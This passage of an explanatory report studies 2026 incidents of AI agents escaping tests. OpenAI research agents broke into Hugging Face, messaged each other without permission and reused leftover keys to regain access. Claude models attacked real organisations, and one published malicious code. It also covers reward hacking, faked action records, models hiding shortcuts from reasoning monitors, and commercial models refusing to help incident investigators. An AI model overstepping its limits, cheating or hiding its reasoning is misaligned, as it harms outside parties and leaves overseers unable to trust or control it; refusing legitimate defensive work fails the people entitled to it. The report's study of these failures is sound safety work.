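| **July 20** | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containing them |
| **July 25** | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

The agents worked fastest on Saturday, July 11. Of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 for that day, or about one every 11 seconds. Less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face took more than three times as long to stop them, cutting them off on Monday, about 45 hours after those first commands.

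Hugging Face's security software had raised several alerts, but staff didn't treat them as urgent and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alert now reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. AI also helped the company by flagging the break-in and reconstructing the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models the company tried first refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to a model with public weights, which it ran on its own computers.

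The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face stopped it. Many agents' runs ended around the start of July 12, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR doesn't know why. The agents took about 3,900 actions that day and 1,100 the next. We therefore don't know how long Hugging Face would have needed to stop the attack if all the agents had kept going.

OpenAI responded far more slowly. It began containing the agents 12 days after they regained internet access and 55 days after they first reached the internet in May. The July 19 alert came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, so the company might have taken longer if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face.

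The agents' speed explains only part of this delay. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages would need about 194 hours to read them, or nearly five working weeks. But nobody had to read them all to know that agents were communicating without permission, because staff had seen this in May and again in June. The sensing part of OpenAI's control loop had worked, but the information didn't reach the leaders who handled the failure in July. They didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

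### Sudden, gradual or a contained accident?

The loss of control was sudden for Hugging Face, because the agents spread through its systems before anyone could respond. It was gradual for OpenAI, which had several chances over about ten weeks to stop a problem that its own staff had seen. It was also both active, because the agents got around the barriers, and passive, because staff let the test continue.

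This claim of gradual loss is easy to check, unlike most, because each missed step has a date. But the steps were all missed at one company, so they are evidence about how organisations miss warnings, not about whether society is slowly losing control.

People contained the incident. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to security tests, and that they changed no public models. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident is a deviation, the mildest of three grades. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, compares it to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law.

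The harm was small partly because the agents had a narrow goal. They gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's code, but the company's review found they hadn't altered its published software. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, so agents with the same access and a different goal could have done much more damage. Judging the incident by its damage therefore understates how much control Hugging Face lost.

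OpenAI also found it harder to shut everything down than the size of the incident suggests. On July 19, agents running on another research model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Staff reported shutting down all work with the first model's family by July 23, but they found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29. A law requiring companies to be able to turn off their models would have to require them to know where every copy is running.

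### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

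Claude models could reach the internet without escaping their test environment, because the testing partner's machines had a connection that neither the partner nor Anthropic knew about. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One model, Mythos 5, published a software package containing hidden malicious code, which ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. It had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

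Of the other two models, the older one recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. The newer one stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but acknowledges that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. The models seemed to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

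OpenAI has since disclosed more cases, starting in September with the first six reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Fortune (2026) describes another group of OpenAI's agents that used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to communicate for about two months.

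On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and disclosed only 27 of these cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The headline calls this an admission by OpenAI, but the article attributes the figure to the lawsuit. The state also alleges that another agent escaped during training on September 20, and that the pause OpenAI announced in response lasted only five days.

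METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Counts like this can't show how quickly the problem is growing, because each defines an incident differently and companies looked much harder after July. Outsiders also depend heavily on the companies for information. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

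### Why the agents cheated

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common as training went on. The cheating earned rewards, which made the model more likely to do it again.

To test how far this effect can go, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks, all of which allowed cheating, and then put it into simulations of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other companies' simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy the program grading it. Neither the same model before this training nor several of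 Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

This is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can be enough to produce such behaviour. It doesn't prove that this was the cause in July, and Anthropic doesn't think that cheating in training explains every alignment problem. But when Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 to check them, it flagged more than 10 percent for problems such as cheating, broken instructions and configuration errors.

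### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Most of what people know about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, the text a model produces while working on a problem. OpenAI plans to have AI monitors read much more of this text so that staff can step in sooner. The plan depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries hard not to train models on their written reasoning because it is concerned that doing so would teach them to hide their actual reasoning. For example, a penalty for taking shortcuts might teach a model to keep taking them without writing about them.

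Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them, and a monitor catches exactly the ones the model mentions. The monitor misses 10. If a penalty then teaches the model to mention only 40 while taking as many shortcuts as before, the monitor misses 60. Staff would also see fewer than half as many reported problems, which they could easily mistake for an improvement.

The penalty alone would make the model less likely to write about shortcuts, even if it had no plan to deceive anyone. Christiano has a similar worry that tests for honesty favour the systems that are best at seeming honest.

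Companies can accidentally train on a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that several faulty settings had caused it to do this in a fraction of its runs, and it has since changed its systems to make such errors less likely.

### How strong the evidence from tests is

Before these incidents, almost all the evidence about loss of control came from experiments. In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 of these experiments, looking for eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control.

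| Property | What it means | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic deception** | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| **Reward hacking** | Earning rewards in ways the developers didn't intend | Weakly plausible |
| **Self-preservation** | Avoiding shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
| **Goal misgeneralisation** | Applying the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
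| **Persuasion** | Changing what people think or do | Weakly plausible |
| **Agency** | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| **Situational awareness** | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |
| **Autonomous replication** | Copying itself and running without help | Speculative |

Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each experiment measured the property, whether it covered the whole property and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single clearly insufficient rating made an experiment's evidence "speculative". Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication reached opposite conclusions.

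The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. The main weakness was realism, since none of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence came out weak even though Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a realistic test of whether an AI system can escape might let it escape.

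The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out every model involved in the 2026 incidents. Those incidents have some of the realism that the experiments lacked, and they are much stronger evidence of reward hacking because the agents cheated by attacking real companies without being told to.

The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. OpenAI's agents worked out which test they were taking but were wrong about how OpenAI scored it, and Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. A model that often makes such mistakes would struggle to time the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes, but the mistakes could still lead it to do harm.

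METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. The theory of self-preservation doesn't lead people to expect this. An agent that cares little about its own survival isn't necessarily easier to control, since switching it off does little good if others carry on with the same project.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes METR noticed were small trials, and the agents nearly always reasoned about fooling the scoring program, not people. METR can't rule out that it missed larger ones. Its researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

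Before the summer, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had reached a judgement similar to that of Uuk and colleagues. Since then, AI agents have escaped from a test and broken into another company, so a short, local loss of control is no longer hypothetical. No published account describes agents that people could not stop after finding them. The evidence for a permanent loss of control still consists mainly of arguments.

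### What the tests leave out

All of this evidence concerns systems whose misbehavior people could observe, at least afterwards. Uuk and colleagues deliberately left out passive loss of control, and an experiment on a single model could hardly detect it. Some studies of how people react to AI are relevant to passive loss, but much less directly.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how British people feel about officials giving tasks to AI. Participants read short descriptions of either people or AI helping to collect taxes, pay welfare benefits or assess the risk of releasing someone on bail. Some descriptions stressed the efficiency of AI, and others stressed one of three problems: nobody can easily see how the system reaches its decisions, the government can't easily go back to working without it, or citizens have no clear way to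 challenge it.

Descriptions of efficient AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions stressed any of the three problems, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. This happened in all three public services. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", because early benefits could encourage governments to use more AI before the downsides become obvious.

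The experiment measured how people felt after reading a few sentences, which may not match how much control they actually have. It still bears on the disagreement between Kulveit's group, who fear that people would lose influence without much objection, and Jedlička, who expects them to resist. Participants sensed a loss of control even when the description was favourable, which fits Jedlička's view. But they also trusted the government more, so they might not have objected. Their trust clearly fell only when somebody spelled out the problem.

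The evidence on lost skills is also thin. The small study of doctors who became worse at finding bowel growths without AI shows that skills can fade quickly. It doesn't show whether a hospital would notice in time or how long the doctors would need to regain their skills.

AI companies have provided some evidence about how well people keep checking AI's work, without setting out to study it. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each task the monitoring software flagged, and a backlog built up. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. For most of its tests, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records, and only afterwards. OpenAI's staff similarly received a correct warning in June and let the test continue.

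These people probably understand the risks of AI better than almost anyone else who has to check its work, so a tax office or a hospital might well do worse. On the other hand, AI companies were changing their systems unusually quickly. Anthropic was also able to stop for a month and rebuild its checks because its staff could still do the work and the pause cost the company relatively little. No one has yet followed an ordinary institution long enough to learn whether it could do the same after ten years of relying on AI.
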